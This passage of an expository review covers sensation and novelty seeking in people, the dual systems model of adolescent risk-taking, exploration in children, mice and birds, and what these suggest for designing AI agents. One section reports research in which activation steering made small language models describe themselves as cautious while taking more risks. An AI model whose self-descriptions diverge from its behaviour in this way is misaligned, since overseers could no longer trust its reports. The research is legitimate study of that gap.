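Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that the score accounts for, which is 9–16% for driving, about 7% for alcohol and 2% for the balloon task. Maples-Keller and colleagues describe medium to strong effects for drugs other than alcohol, but they give no pooled figure for those drugs or for sport. Skydivers, surfers and rock climbers tend to score high, racing drivers and hockey players tend to score in the middle, and golfers tend to score lower.

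Some of these correlations are partly circular. The disinhibition subscale concerns parties, sex and alcohol, so it should predict drinking even if no deeper trait underlies both. It was also the subscale that best predicted drug use in a study that followed people for 20 months.

A high score does not indicate whether someone's risk-taking will do harm. One study compared a control group with prisoners, people who played dangerous sports, and people who took risks to help others, such as firefighters. Thrill and adventure seeking was the only measure that distinguished all three groups from the control group.

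### Questionnaires and tasks disagree

The weak result for the balloon task is typical. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, had 1,507 adults complete 39 measures of risk-taking in a day. The measures included Zuckerman's four subscales, several gambling tasks and reports of activities such as smoking. On average, questionnaire scores correlated at 0.20 with one another, 0.13 with the reported activities and only 0.06 with the tasks. The tasks correlated at only 0.08 with one another. Ranking people by their average performance across the tasks gave almost the same spread as ranking them at random.

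Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, found much the same in data from 579,114 people. Correlations between questionnaires and tasks were around 0.1 or lower. The tasks were also unreliable, with an estimated reliability of 0.25 against 0.61 for the questionnaires. Unreliable measures cannot correlate strongly even if they measure exactly the same thing, and here the ceiling would be

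√(0.61 × 0.25) ≈ 0.39

The observed correlations are far below that, so noise is only part of the explanation. Bagaïni and colleagues suggest that laboratory tasks may be so structured that personality has little effect on how people behave in them. The tasks also deal almost entirely with money, whereas Zuckerman's items mostly do not.

The 2014 meta-analysis *Toward a theory of distinct types of "impulsive" behaviors* found that questionnaires and tasks each predict substance use, gambling and delinquency, and that the two together predict them better than either alone.

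### Sensation seeking without impulsivity

The same meta-analysis grouped the questionnaires by how their scores varied together. Sensation seeking grouped with extraversion, while lack of restraint formed a separate factor. This fits the weak correlation Wong and colleagues found between sensation seeking and impulsivity. Sex differences also vary by trait. In *Sex differences in impulsivity*, another meta-analysis, men scored 0.41 standard deviations higher than women on sensation seeking, but only 0.08 higher on poor self-control.

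Impulsivity and sensation seeking are both associated with risk-taking. Asp, Abed and Millroth (2026), in *General risk preference comes up short when predicting risk-taking frequency*, asked 760 people how often they did various risky things. Impulsivity was the stronger predictor (standardised coefficient 0.34, against 0.20 for sensation seeking), and each trait contributed when the other was in the model. Of the two, only impulsivity predicted procrastination and economic risks, while sensation seeking predicted social risks.

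Many sensation seekers plan carefully, like the skydiver who checks every strap. Maples-Keller and colleagues suspect that sensation seeking leads to harm mostly when combined with other traits, such as weak impulse control or callousness. They cite one study in which sensation seeking and impulsivity interacted to predict risky sex. If they are right, an AI agent strongly attracted to novelty need not be reckless, provided something else restrains it.

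### Heritability and the DRD4 gene

Twin studies compare identical twins, who share essentially all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins' scores correlate at 0.6 and fraternal twins' at 0.3, the simplest estimate of heritability is twice the difference, or 0.6. Genetic differences would then account for 60% of the variation in scores in that group, assuming both kinds of twins have equally similar upbringings. It would not mean that genes determine 60% of any one person's score.

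Maples-Keller and colleagues report heritability estimates of 0.48 to 0.63 for the four subscales in Dutch twins. Adding other siblings widened the range to 0.29 to 0.65 for women and 0.34 to 0.60 for men. In another study of 2,562 sibling pairs, genes accounted for more than 80% of the differences in how much scores changed during early adolescence, when sensation seeking usually rises.

In the 1990s, researchers thought that DRD4, the gene for the D4 dopamine receptor, was one of the genes that influence sensation seeking. A stretch of this gene 48 DNA letters long repeats a different number of times in different people. *No association of DRD2, DRD3, and tyrosine hydroxylase gene polymorphisms*, a Japanese study of other dopamine genes, credits Ebstein and colleagues with first linking the repeat to novelty seeking, a trait from another questionnaire that largely overlaps with Zuckerman's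 sensation seeking. *A Developmental Behavior-Genetic Perspective on Alcoholism Risk*, a 1998 review, gave reason for caution by comparing the finding to an earlier link between a different dopamine receptor gene and alcoholism, which other laboratories could not reliably repeat.

Meta-analyses have not confirmed the link between the repeat and novelty seeking. The review *Dopamine in Sports* describes an analysis of 20 studies with 3,907 participants that found no overall association. Longer versions of the gene were associated with higher scores in 13 of the studies and lower scores in the other seven. A later analysis of 36 studies also found no association with the repeat. It did find one with C-521T, a single-letter change elsewhere in DRD4, but that result came from only 11 studies, and the variant would explain at most 3% of the variation in novelty seeking.

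So the heritability estimates still hold, but DRD4 explains little or none of the estimated heritability. Maples-Keller and colleagues think many genes contribute, each with a small effect. Genome-wide studies can test that possibility better than studies of a single candidate gene because they examine variants across all the chromosomes, but they need very large samples.

The failure also weakens claims that relied on the repeat. For example, one study of 39 populations found that the long versions were more common in populations that had migrated furthest, which looked like evidence that novelty seekers had led the migrations. If the long versions do not affect novelty seeking, the pattern needs another explanation, such as shared ancestry.

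### What scores leave open about mechanism

These studies show that people differ fairly consistently in how they describe themselves, that genes contribute to the differences, and that the answers are somewhat related to how people live. They do not show which process produces the behaviour. Two people may both love caving and get the same score, one because new places attract her strongly (strong neophilia) and the other because the dark frightens him very little (weak neophobia).

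Cause and effect can also run in either direction. High sensation seekers rate dangerous activities as less risky in hindsight than low scorers do. They may take risks because they see little danger, or see little danger because they have taken risks without harm. Asp and colleagues surveyed people only once, so they cannot tell which came first. Respondents also reported both their own personality and their own risky behaviour, so anyone who likes to appear daring would score higher on both.

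### What a language model's answers measure

A language model's score on a personality questionnaire may not describe a trait. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) lists other things the score might reflect, including safety training, the wording of the prompt and uncertainty about whether a question written for people applies to a machine. Models are also good at answering in character. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, found that GPT-4 gave consistent answers when given personality scores to imitate. Models given only a person's social-media posts did not consistently reproduce that person's answers.

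*How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025), from the bank NatWest and University College London, tested whether a personality given in a prompt also changes choices. It used the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), a scheme that often treats sensation seeking as part of extraversion. The researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4o to respond in keeping with a list of adjectives, such as "very messy" and "very careless", varying one trait at a time. They then asked what sum it would accept in place of each of 56 gambles, and fitted its answers to a standard model of choice in which a gain of x dollars has the value

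v(x) = x^α

An α of 1 means neutrality towards risk, and a lower α means more caution. At 0.88, a typical value for people, an even chance of $100 or nothing is worth about $45 instead of $50, ignoring the model's separate adjustment for how people perceive probabilities.

Without a personality prompt, GPT-4o was close to risk-neutral. Higher openness went with a higher α (r = 0.63), as did higher extraversion, though less strongly (r = 0.28). The other three traits had no significant relation to α. Research on people also links openness with taking risks for gains. In the older GPT-4-Turbo, however, higher openness went with a lower α, and no prompt made GPT-4o prefer risk when it stood to gain. The experiment shows that GPT-4o can apply a description of a person to a gamble, but not that the model has the traits described when it isn't prompted with them.

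In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' questionnaire answers predict their behaviour. They gave 12 models personality questionnaires and several tasks, including one that measures risk-taking. Only about 24% of the associations between traits and tasks were significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction that human studies would predict, against 50% by chance. Telling a model to be agreeable greatly changed its questionnaire answers but had no detectable effect on how readily it gave in to a user's opinion. For the largest Qwen model, however, 82% of associations ran in the human direction, so the results for small models may not hold for larger ones.

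The Big Five might be too broad to predict a particular choice. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, therefore also asked 11 models what they intended to do in a specific task. In a card game that measures risk-taking, stated intentions correlated with choices at 0.22 when the questions and the game were in the same conversation, and at 0.12 when they were in separate ones. Only 3 of 88 correlations between Big Five scores and choices were significant, fewer than expected by chance, and two of those were in the opposite direction to the one predicted.

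Questionnaire and task scores barely correlate in people, as in models. But people's scores also predict some of what they do outside the laboratory, and these studies provide no comparable evidence for models.

Researchers can, however, intervene inside a language model. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) did this with four small models whose weights are public. They recorded how each model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes from text, differed between descriptions of risk-taking and cautious people. They then added or subtracted that difference while the model answered questionnaires or made choices. One set of descriptions came from Zuckerman's account of thrill seeking, and others described the Big Five personality traits or a willingness to take particular risks.

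These additions clearly changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests. They did not clearly change choices in any of 40 tests with the card game and a version of the balloon task, including the eight that used thrill seeking. Larger additions made no difference. When the researchers instead derived the addition from the model's own cautious and risky choices, its choices changed in all 16 tests, but its questionnaire answers hardly changed. However, an addition derived from one game kept only 7% of its effect in the other.

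The researchers could combine the two kinds of addition to make a model describe itself as more cautious while it took more risks. The models were small and made single decisions, so a large agent on a long task might behave differently. Training may also make a model's self-descriptions match its behavior more closely. The researchers cite earlier work in which models trained on risky choices later described themselves as risk-seeking.

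### Can an artificial agent have a novelty-seeking trait?

A trait is a lasting difference between individuals that appears in many situations, not a single instance of exploring. The concept of a trait passes the problem test for any agent that must repeatedly choose between familiar and unfamiliar options, because such an agent needs some general level of willingness to try the unfamiliar.

The component test is already difficult for language models. Changing the activations that distinguish a thrill seeker from a cautious person altered what the models said about themselves but not what they chose, so these activations, an obvious candidate, fail the intervention test. However, those experiments measured risk-taking, and neither game rewarded a model for trying something new, so a component for novelty seeking could still exist without having appeared in them.

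Reinforcement learners offer a better counterpart of the human trait because the weight on their novelty reward is an identifiable component. Pleines and colleagues showed its effect by raising it tenfold, but only in one game and with a reward for map coordinates, which many other tasks lack. The weight is therefore a plausible counterpart but not yet an established one. Researchers could test it by training agents with different weights in several unrelated environments and checking whether the same weights produce the most exploration in each. Even then, the comparison would be incomplete because no questionnaire, twin or gene study has identified the human component that the weight would correspond to.

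## Age comparisons and adolescent risk-taking

Questionnaires can show that one person seeks novelty more than another, but not which process causes the difference. Comparing people of different ages may help. If the attraction to novelty and the ability to restrain it change at different times of life, they probably depend on separate mechanisms, and the designer of an AI agent might be able to adjust one without changing the other.

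### The dual systems model

According to the dual systems model, two brain systems mature on different timetables. *The value of the dual systems model of adolescent risk-taking* (Strang, Chein and Steinberg, 2013) describes the first as a reward-processing system centred on the ventral striatum (a structure deep in the brain) and part of the prefrontal cortex. It becomes more reactive around puberty and less so in adulthood. The second system supports planning and impulse control. It relies on other parts of the prefrontal cortex and on regions further back, and it improves slowly until at least the end of adolescence. Teenagers are therefore strongly drawn to exciting things while their ability to deliberately control their thoughts, feelings and actions in pursuit of a goal (self-regulation) is still developing.

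The model predicts that risk-taking peaks in middle adolescence, at about 15, because the gap between the two systems is widest then.

### The 11-country study

Most early tests of the model took place in the United States and western Europe. *Around the world, adolescence is a time of heightened sensation seeking* (Steinberg, Icenogle and colleagues, 2017) analysed data from 5,105 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries: the United States, Colombia, Kenya, Jordan, Sweden, Italy, Cyprus, India, China, Thailand and the Philippines. The researchers averaged three measures into a score for sensation seeking and another three into a score for self-regulation.

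The researchers measured sensation seeking with six items from Zuckerman's scale, chosen to exclude impulsivity. Participants also played a card game in which two decks made money over time and two lost it, and they scored higher if they played the good decks more often by the end. In a driving game, they met 20 traffic lights. Stopping at a yellow light delayed them by three seconds, while driving on caused no delay unless the car crashed, which delayed them by about six.

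For self-regulation, participants answered six items about planning. In the Stroop task, they named the ink colour of words that spelled a different colour. In the Tower of London, they moved balls between rods to match a picture, and a longer pause before the first move counted as better impulse control. The table gives the averages for four of the seven age groups.

| Measure | Age 10–11 | Age 14–15 | Age 18–21 | Age 26–30 |
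|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported sensation seeking (0–100) | 56.0 | 56.8 | 62.2 | 56.2 |
| Rise in use of good decks (percentage points) | 5.4 | 6.0 | 8.8 | 7.1 |
| Traffic lights run (%) | 41.7 | 45.0 | 43.5 | 38.7 |
| Self-reported planning (0–100) | 69.6 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.0 |
| Correct answers in the Stroop task (%) | 85.7 | 90.7 | 93.1 | 92.5 |
| Pause in the Tower of London (seconds) | 4.4 | 5.1 | 6.2 | 6.5 |

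The combined sensation-seeking score peaked at 19 and fell during the twenties. Self-regulation was highest at 24 and did not change detectably after 25. The curves have the shapes the model predicts, but the rise in sensation seeking is small. Self-reports rose by about six points between childhood and the peak, while people of the same age typically differed from the average by 28.

The three measures of sensation seeking also may not capture the same thing. Their correlations with one another were only 0.03 to 0.07, and those among the self-regulation measures were similarly weak, at 0.04 to 0.08. Steinberg and colleagues had expected weak correlations and point out that each measure of sensation seeking still peaked in adolescence. But the card game rewards people for learning which decks are good, so its score partly reflects learning. In the driving game, running a yellow light saves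 time on average whenever the chance of a crash is below one half, so someone could run lights without enjoying risk.

When Steinberg and colleagues analysed each country separately, sensation seeking rose and then fell with age in seven of them, but it kept rising in Jordan and showed no clear relation to age in Colombia, Cyprus or Sweden. Self-regulation did not rise significantly in India or Jordan. They found no common factor that would explain these exceptions. The study compared different people at each age instead of following the same people as they grew up, so differences between generations could account for some of the rise and fall.

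In a companion analysis, *Interaction of reward seeking and self-regulation in the prediction of risk taking*, Duell, Steinberg and colleagues (2016) found that reward seeking and self-regulation had largely independent associations with risk-taking. These associations were not unique to adolescence and varied between cultures. If adolescents take risks because they combine a strong drive with weak control, that combination should matter more than either trait alone, and most of all in adolescence. The 11-country data therefore support the model's two age curves better than its explanation of why teenagers take risks.

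### Inexperience, opportunity and exploration

The real-world peak in risk-taking also comes later than the model predicts. *Examining the link between adolescent brain development and risk taking* (Willoughby, Good and colleagues, 2013) describes a study that followed 4,412 Canadian high-school students. Their drinking, smoking, drug use and delinquency were all highest in the final year, at 17 or 18. University students drank even more. Weak self-control does not easily explain their heavier drinking, since people who go on to university tend to be less impulsive at school than their classmates. Moving away from home gives them more opportunity to drink, which seems a simpler explanation.

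Willoughby and colleagues also think that researchers exaggerate the danger. In the United States in 2009, accidents, suicide and homicide killed 6.8 of every 100,000 people aged 10 to 14 and 38.9 of every 100,000 aged 15 to 19. The rate for the older group was much higher, but it was still less than one death per 2,000 teenagers a year, and the rate was higher again among people in their early twenties. Duell, Steinberg and Icenogle (2018), in *Age Patterns in Risk Taking Across the World*, likewise found that risk-taking that endangers health peaked later than other kinds. Age patterns also varied more between countries in real life than in the laboratory, as one would expect if local opportunities matter.

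Daniel Romer, Valerie Reyna and Theodore Satterthwaite argue in *Beyond stereotypes of adolescent risk taking* that much adolescent risk-taking is exploration by people who lack experience. They argue that only a minority of teenagers have poor control, which usually shows before adolescence. Romer followed a group of young people in Philadelphia and found that sensation seekers tried drugs but did not typically go on to use them regularly. Those whose drug use increased were much more likely to be impulsive.

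Laboratory gambling studies support part of this argument. Risk-taking declines from childhood onwards in tasks that state the odds or let people learn them quickly. Romer and his co-authors cite a 2015 meta-analysis by Defoe and colleagues that found this decline, especially when participants could choose a certain reward instead of a gamble. For example, children are more likely than teenagers, and teenagers more likely than adults, to give up a sure $2 for an even chance of $4 or nothing. *Adolescents' heightened risk-seeking in a probabilistic gambling task* is consistent with the decline from adolescence to adulthood, since its young adolescents chose risky wheels of fortune more often than its adults did.

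The pattern may differ when the odds are unknown. In one experiment that Romer and his co-authors describe, adolescents accepted unknown odds more readily than adults, who gave up a good deal of expected money to avoid them. This tolerance could be useful to someone who has much to learn and, like a gambler with many turns left, a long time to use it. As people gain experience, more of the risks they meet are familiar, so their risk-taking would fall even if their attraction to novelty did not.

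Age differences in risk-taking also depend on the task later in life. According to *Heterogeneity in Risk-Taking During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a meta-analysis of 29 studies by Mata and colleagues found that older participants took more risks than younger ones in the card game with good and bad decks, but fewer in the balloon task. Mata and colleagues concluded that results depend heavily on how much learning a task requires. A gambling score that changes with age may therefore reflect differences in learning speed rather than in liking for risk.

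### The defenders' reply

In 2012 the psychologists Pfeifer and Allen criticised the dual-systems model of adolescent risk-taking. Their main objections were that few studies had linked brain development to real-world behaviour, that a reactive reward system is sometimes associated with good outcomes and an active control system with bad ones, and that brain development is more complicated than the model implies.

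Strang and colleagues reply to the first objection that brain-imaging studies have been too small to settle the matter. Even if brain activity and behaviour correlated at 0.5, a study would need 60 participants for an 80% chance of detecting the link at a strict threshold, and most developmental studies had fewer than 40 in each age group. This is a fair defence against calling the model false, but it also means the brain evidence for the model was thin. *Beyond stereotypes of adolescent risk taking* cites a study that found no relation between the mismatch in participants' brain development and the risks they reported. That study scanned 33 people three times as they grew up, which by the same reasoning is too small a sample to rule out a relation.

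Their answer to the second point is more convincing. In the model, a strong response to reward is not necessarily harmful, because a teenager may use it to earn money or win admiration. Other researchers now study such benefits directly. Duell (2025) reports promising results in several countries from a questionnaire designed to measure positive risk-taking, meaning socially acceptable risks that may help a young person develop.

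On the third point, Strang and colleagues argue that immature control can appear as either more or less activity in the prefrontal cortex. Adolescents should show less activity than adults if a task measures how readily they use control, and more if it measures how much effort control takes them. This may be true, but it makes the model hard to refute unless researchers decide in advance which one a task measures, which Strang and colleagues admit is difficult.

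Later longitudinal studies have given the model partial support at best. *On Imbalance of Impulse Control and Sensation Seeking and Adolescent Risk* looked for people whose sensation seeking was stronger than their impulse control in middle adolescence and weaker from late adolescence onwards. None of the three developmental patterns it identified fully matched this, although in one group impulse control became the stronger of the two by early adulthood. *Behavioral Control and Reward Sensitivity in Adolescents' Risk Taking Behavior* (Peeters, Oldehinkel and Vollebergh, 2017) found that among 715 Dutch adolescents, self-reported control at age 11 was the best predictor of later alcohol and cannabis use. This fits the view that the teenagers most at risk already differ from others before adolescence.

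*Socioemotional and Executive Control Mismatch in Adolescence and Risks for Initiating Drinking* (Zhao, Milecki and colleagues, 2025) provides the best recent evidence for the model. The researchers followed 633 young Americans who drank little or nothing at the start for up to nine years, during which 238 began to drink heavily. They combined brain scans and test results into three scores for the socioemotional system and four for executive control. Before they began drinking heavily, the 238 scored higher than the other participants on two of the socioemotional measures, by 0.13 and 0.18 on standardised scales, but the groups did not differ on any of the control measures until after the heavy drinking had started.

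Zhao and colleagues interpret this as support for an imbalance between the systems. The evidence supports the model's claim about the reward-driven system more than its claim about control, since future drinkers had no detectable weakness in control. One of the two early differences was in a score that reflected how much trouble a participant's friends got into, so that difference may partly describe the friends rather than the participant.

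### Peers, passengers and learner drivers

*Adolescent and adult risk-taking in virtual social contexts* reports an experiment in which 64 adolescents and adults chose between safer and riskier gambles in private, while observed, or after receiving advice. In private, the two age groups did not differ significantly on the high-risk gambles. Adolescents took more risks than adults when observed (d = 0.95, or nearly one standard deviation) and after advice to play safe (d = 0.90). But adults followed advice to take the risk more than adolescents did (d = 0.68), so the adolescents were not simply easier to influence.

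*Beyond stereotypes of adolescent risk taking* cites studies in which teenage drivers with peers in the car took more risks than usual only if they believed that these passengers expected aggressive driving.

Governments can protect inexperienced drivers by teaching them about the risks or by limiting the situations in which they drive. Graduated driver licensing takes the second approach. Learners first drive only under supervision, then alone but often not late at night or with several young passengers, and later receive a full licence. This lets them gain experience before they are allowed to drive in the most dangerous situations. The scheme would make sense whether inexperience or immature control causes most crashes, so its success would not show which explanation is right.

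In American surveys since 1975, adolescents used less of a drug in years when they thought it more dangerous, according to *Beyond stereotypes of adolescent risk taking*. The correlation between use and perceived risk was −0.83 for alcohol, −0.80 for cigarettes and −0.63 for marijuana. This suggests that adolescent risk-taking does not result from a fixed imbalance in the brain, because information about risk should then have little effect. However, these are correlations between national averages, which can be high even if no individual changed their behaviour because of a lesson. Prices, laws and fashions could have moved both use and perceived risk. The correlations show that adolescents' behaviour is not fixed, but they do not measure what a course on risk achieves, or how many crashes it would prevent compared with a restricted licence.

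### Children explore more, adults more effectively

Teenagers' real lives mix novelty with danger, friends and opportunity. *Developmental changes in exploration resemble stochastic optimization* (Giron, Ciranka and colleagues, 2023) studied exploration without those complications. In the study, 281 people aged 5 to 55 played a game in which they searched a grid of 64 tiles for points. In each round they made 25 choices, each time either uncovering a new tile or returning to one they had already tried. Nearby tiles tended to give similar numbers of points.

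The five- and six-year-olds uncovered more distinct tiles than they would have by choosing at random. They rarely returned to a good tile, and their average earnings fell towards the end of a round. Older participants tried fewer tiles and still found higher payoffs. The youngest children preferred tiles next to the one they had just chosen and earned more than random choices would have, so they were not acting at random.

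To find out what changes with age, the researchers fitted a reinforcement-learning model to the choices. It gives each tile x a value

value(x) = expected reward(x) + β × uncertainty(x)

and then chooses tiles with a probability proportional to exp(value / τ). The bonus β makes uncertain tiles more attractive, while the "temperature" τ makes choices more random. A third setting, λ, controls how far the model generalises from one tile to its neighbours.

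Suppose a familiar tile has an expected reward of 0.6 and an uncertainty of 0.1, and an unfamiliar tile has an expected reward of 0.5 and an uncertainty of 0.4. With β at 0.1, the familiar tile has the higher value (0.61 against 0.54). With β at 0.5, the unfamiliar tile does (0.70 against 0.65). A learner with β at 0.5 picks the unfamiliar tile about 84% of the time if τ is 0.03, but about 54% of the time if τ is 0.3.

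All three settings changed quickly in childhood and then levelled off. Randomness fell until about age 8 and the bonus for uncertainty until about 9, while generalisation increased until about 13. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that adolescents seek novelty because they explore more, since the exploration settings in this game had been stable for about a decade by the age when sensation seeking peaks. *Stochastic decisions support optimal foraging of volatile environments* proposes that adolescents' novelty seeking may come from more random exploration, which would suit changeable surroundings. The grid did not change during a round, so these results neither support that proposal nor rule it out. The game also involved no thrill or danger, which may be what attracts teenagers.

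### Development as gradual cooling

Psychologists often compare growing up to simulated annealing, a search method named after the slow cooling of metal. The program starts with one solution and proposes a small change. It always accepts an improvement and sometimes accepts a change for the worse, commonly with probability exp(−loss / temperature). It accepts a loss of 1 about 61% of the time at a temperature of 2, and about 14% of the time at 0.5. The program lowers the temperature as it runs, so it searches widely at first and later makes only small improvements.

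Giron and colleagues tested the comparison by calculating how well a million combinations of β, τ and λ would perform on the grid. They then ran annealing and a related method, stochastic hill climbing, from the settings of five- and six-year-olds to search for better ones. The most successful version, hill climbing with rapid early cooling, followed a path similar to children's development until around ages 14 to 17, when the two diverged. Adults ended up with less generalisation and a smaller bonus for uncertainty than the algorithm did. But no algorithm found settings that reliably earned more than those of adults aged 25 to 55.

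In this comparison, cooling describes a narrowing search for a good way of exploring, as well as a decline in the randomness of individual choices. Children differed more from one another than adults did, as if each were trying a different strategy. The researchers tested each person at only one age, so they did not observe anyone change strategy. The method also describes how exploration develops without identifying what causes the changes.

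### Persistence in young and adult mice

In mice, nerve fibres that run from the cortex to the dorsal raphe, a brainstem region with many serotonin-releasing neurons, may cause one such change. In *Maturation of cortical input to dorsal raphe nucleus increases behavioral persistence*, Gutierrez-Castellanos, Sarra and colleagues (2024) found that only 7% of the raphe neurons they tested received input from these fibres in mice aged three to four weeks, compared with 82% in adult mice aged seven to eight weeks. Fibres from the cortex to another region, the nucleus accumbens, did not change over the same period.

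The researchers then put thirsty mice in a box with two water ports, only one of which worked at a time. Each attempt at the working port had a 90% chance of giving water and a 90% chance of switching the supply to the other port. Adults made 3.65 attempts per visit, while juveniles made 2.92. The adults' extra attempts brought them no more water, since the port had usually stopped working by then, and the two groups earned water at similar rates.

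The researchers tested whether the connection causes persistence by using a virus to kill the cortical neurons that supply it in seven adult mice. These mice made 2.80 attempts per visit, much like juveniles, while eight control mice made 3.99. This is stronger evidence than two similar age curves because the researchers changed the suspected cause. But the groups were small, and the killed neurons also sent branches to other regions, including the striatum.

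The result also suggests that an animal can explore less without losing interest in new things. The adult mice may have been just as attracted to the other port but had gained a signal that kept them where they were. Wanting novelty less and staying with a choice for longer can produce the same behavior, but a designer would need a smaller novelty reward for the first and a separate rule about when to leave for the second.

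### Reducing exploration during training

Engineers already imitate one part of human development by having many reinforcement learners start training with mostly random actions and take fewer of them as training goes on. A designer could reduce the weight on a novelty reward in the same way, but the Pokémon agent's coordinate reward stays at full strength throughout training.

Such agents pass the problem test because early in training they know little and have a long time to use what they learn, while later they lose more by abandoning a good policy. The components are also easy to identify, since β and τ are numbers in the program. For the intervention test, Giron and colleagues simulated learners with and without the bonus for uncertainty. Only learners with the bonus reproduced the falling earnings of the youngest children, who kept exploring for too long. The researchers also note that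 magnetic stimulation of one frontal region in people can selectively reduce exploration directed at uncertainty.

The bonus therefore works as a counterpart to the children's tendency to explore, at least on this grid. The gradual reduction is only a plausible counterpart, because each simulated learner kept the same settings throughout. The experiment did not test what happens when the settings fall as a single learner gains experience.

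A timetable for reducing exploration also has a drawback, because it depends on the number of training steps rather than on what the agent knows. If the agent then moves to an unfamiliar environment, it will explore as little as an experienced adult even though it has much to learn. Annealing programs sometimes solve a similar problem by "reheating", or raising the temperature again. Designers could also reward information gain, which rises again without a timetable when there is something new to learn.

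### Widening permissions as competence grows

The counterpart of a graduated licence would be permissions that expand as an agent builds a record. An agent that works with files might at first be allowed only to read them, then to edit copies, and later to delete originals. This would limit its opportunities to take risks without changing how strongly novelty attracts it.

Graduated driver licensing addresses a problem that an AI agent also faces once it leaves the simulator and can do irreversible damage. The agent's counterpart to the licence is its list of permissions, which belongs to the system around the agent, just as a licence belongs to the legal system rather than the teenager's brain. Removing a permission obviously prevents the action. The more useful prediction is that an agent whose access widens in stages will do less harm once it has full access than one that had full access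 from the start. Until an experiment compares the two, staged permissions are only a plausible counterpart to graduated licensing.

An agent that has read a thousand files safely has not shown that it can choose which to delete, just as someone who has driven only by day has not shown that they can drive at night. Each stage therefore needs to include supervised practice at the next stage's tasks. Every driver has to take the test, but developers who test one copy of an agent also learn something about identical copies, at least until further training changes the agent.

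### Why puberty does not transfer

The dual systems model attributes the early rise in sensation seeking to puberty. Its supporters think that pubertal hormones alter dopamine activity in the brain's reward system. One evolutionary explanation is that taking risks at the age of peak fertility helped young animals leave home and find mates elsewhere. Neither explanation applies to an artificial agent, which has no hormones and does not need to find a mate. In reinforcement learning, a novelty reward would rise in the middle of training and fall afterwards only if a designer programmed it to.

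Developers can also choose the order in which an agent acquires its drives and restraints. They can train restraint first, leave the novelty reward at zero until that training is complete, or start a new agent from a copy of one that already behaves cautiously. Even in people, the order is less regular than the model predicts, as the results from Jordan show. If an agent's attraction to novelty is stronger than its restraint, the likely cause is how its developers trained it, which they can change.

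## Comparisons between species and studies of wild animals

Developers who can adjust an agent's attraction to novelty must still decide how cautious it should be in a given setting. Studies of wild animals may help, because behavioural ecologists ask when approaching something new improves an animal's chances of surviving and reproducing.

### When exploring pays

Winkler and Leisler (1999), in *Exploration and curiosity in birds*, measure the value of information as how much more an informed animal gains from a decision than an uninformed one. Suppose a bird feeds on a patch of ground that it knows yields 10 seeds an hour, and a second patch is equally likely to yield 4 or 14. An uninformed bird should stay, because the second patch averages only 9. An informed bird would move only if the second patch yielded 14. It would average 12 seeds an hour, so the information is worth 2 seeds an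 hour.

To get it, the bird has to spend an hour at the second patch, which means giving up an average of one seed. If the bird has 100 hours of feeding ahead, the visit is worthwhile unless it has more than about a 16% chance of killing the bird.

If the yield changes at random every hour, information about it is immediately out of date and therefore worthless. If conditions stay the same for many generations, inherited preferences can replace exploration. Winkler and Leisler conclude that continuing to gather information is not worthwhile at either extreme.

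Exploration also varies with diet and habitat. Winkler and Leisler describe a comparison of 61 parrot species in which those that eat nuts spent especially long exploring new objects. This persistence makes sense for animals whose food is often inside shells that take a long time to open. Parrots from islands and forest edges were the quickest to touch the objects.

### Attraction and fear as separate tendencies

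Because an animal can be high or low in both neophilia and neophobia, Mettke-Hofmann (2014), in *Cognitive ecology*, distinguishes four kinds of response to a new object:

| | Weak neophobia | Strong neophobia |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong neophilia** | Approaches and explores | Wavers between approach and avoidance |
| **Weak neophilia** | Takes little interest | Stays away |

A single scale from fear to curiosity cannot explain an animal that wavers between approaching and avoiding a new object, or one that takes little interest in it. Experiments on sparrows, described below, also support treating fear and curiosity as separate tendencies. Two species explored equally varied objects when young but differed greatly in neophobia as adults.

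The distinction matters for artificial agents because removing a novelty reward weakens only the attraction to novelty. This moves the agent towards the bottom left of the table, not the bottom right. It no longer seeks out unfamiliar things but has no reason to avoid one that lies on the way to its goal.

### Two explanations of neophobia

The ornithologist Russell Greenberg proposed the neophobia threshold hypothesis to explain why some species use many foods and habitats while close relatives use few. Greenberg (1999), in *Relationships between juvenile object exploration and ecological specialisation in songbirds*, starts from the observation that young songbirds approach and handle a wide variety of objects. Once independent, they tend to fear new ones. A hungry adult that finds food beside a strange object either gets used to the object or leaves. The stronger its fear, the fewer new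 foods and places it tries and the more it depends on what it explored when young, so strong neophobia produces specialists. The hypothesis also holds that differences between species are largely genetic.

Wild-caught birds behaved as Greenberg expected. Bay-breasted warblers, which eat many kinds of food in winter, fed beside new objects much sooner than chestnut-sided warblers, which mostly pick insects off leaves. Song sparrows, which live in many habitats, fed sooner than swamp sparrows, which specialise in marshes.

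However, when Greenberg hand-reared both kinds of sparrow in identical conditions, the result reversed, with song sparrows more neophobic. He accepts that this damages the simplest form of the hypothesis. Differences in neophobia between wild sparrows may result from their different experiences rather than cause them. Hand-rearing may also have distorted the birds' behaviour, and Greenberg suggests having each species raise the other's young to settle the question.

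The dangerous niche hypothesis explains neophobia as protection, and predicts more of it in species that face more danger or spend time in unfamiliar places. Migratory birds should therefore be more neophobic than residents, because they stop only briefly in many places and have little time to learn the local risks. Both hypotheses could be true. Together they suggest that making an agent more wary of the unfamiliar may protect it from harm but also limit the range of tools and methods it learns to use.

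### The ManyBirds study

The ManyBirds Project, a collaboration of 129 researchers at 77 institutions, tested both hypotheses on a much larger scale. *A large-scale study across the avian clade identifies ecological drivers of neophobia* (Miller, Šlipogor et al., 2025) reports results for 1,439 birds from 136 species and 25 orders.

The researchers used the usual test of neophobia, placing a strange object 10 to 20 centimetres from a bowl of familiar food. The objects were red, yellow, green and blue, with a shiny part and nothing that looked like an eye. Each was between a third and half the size of the bird. In a control trial, usually within 48 hours, the researchers offered the same food without the object. To measure how long the object delayed the bird, they subtracted the time the bird took to touch the food in the control trial from the time it took with the object present. At many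 sites they repeated the pair of trials once or twice, at intervals of about two weeks.
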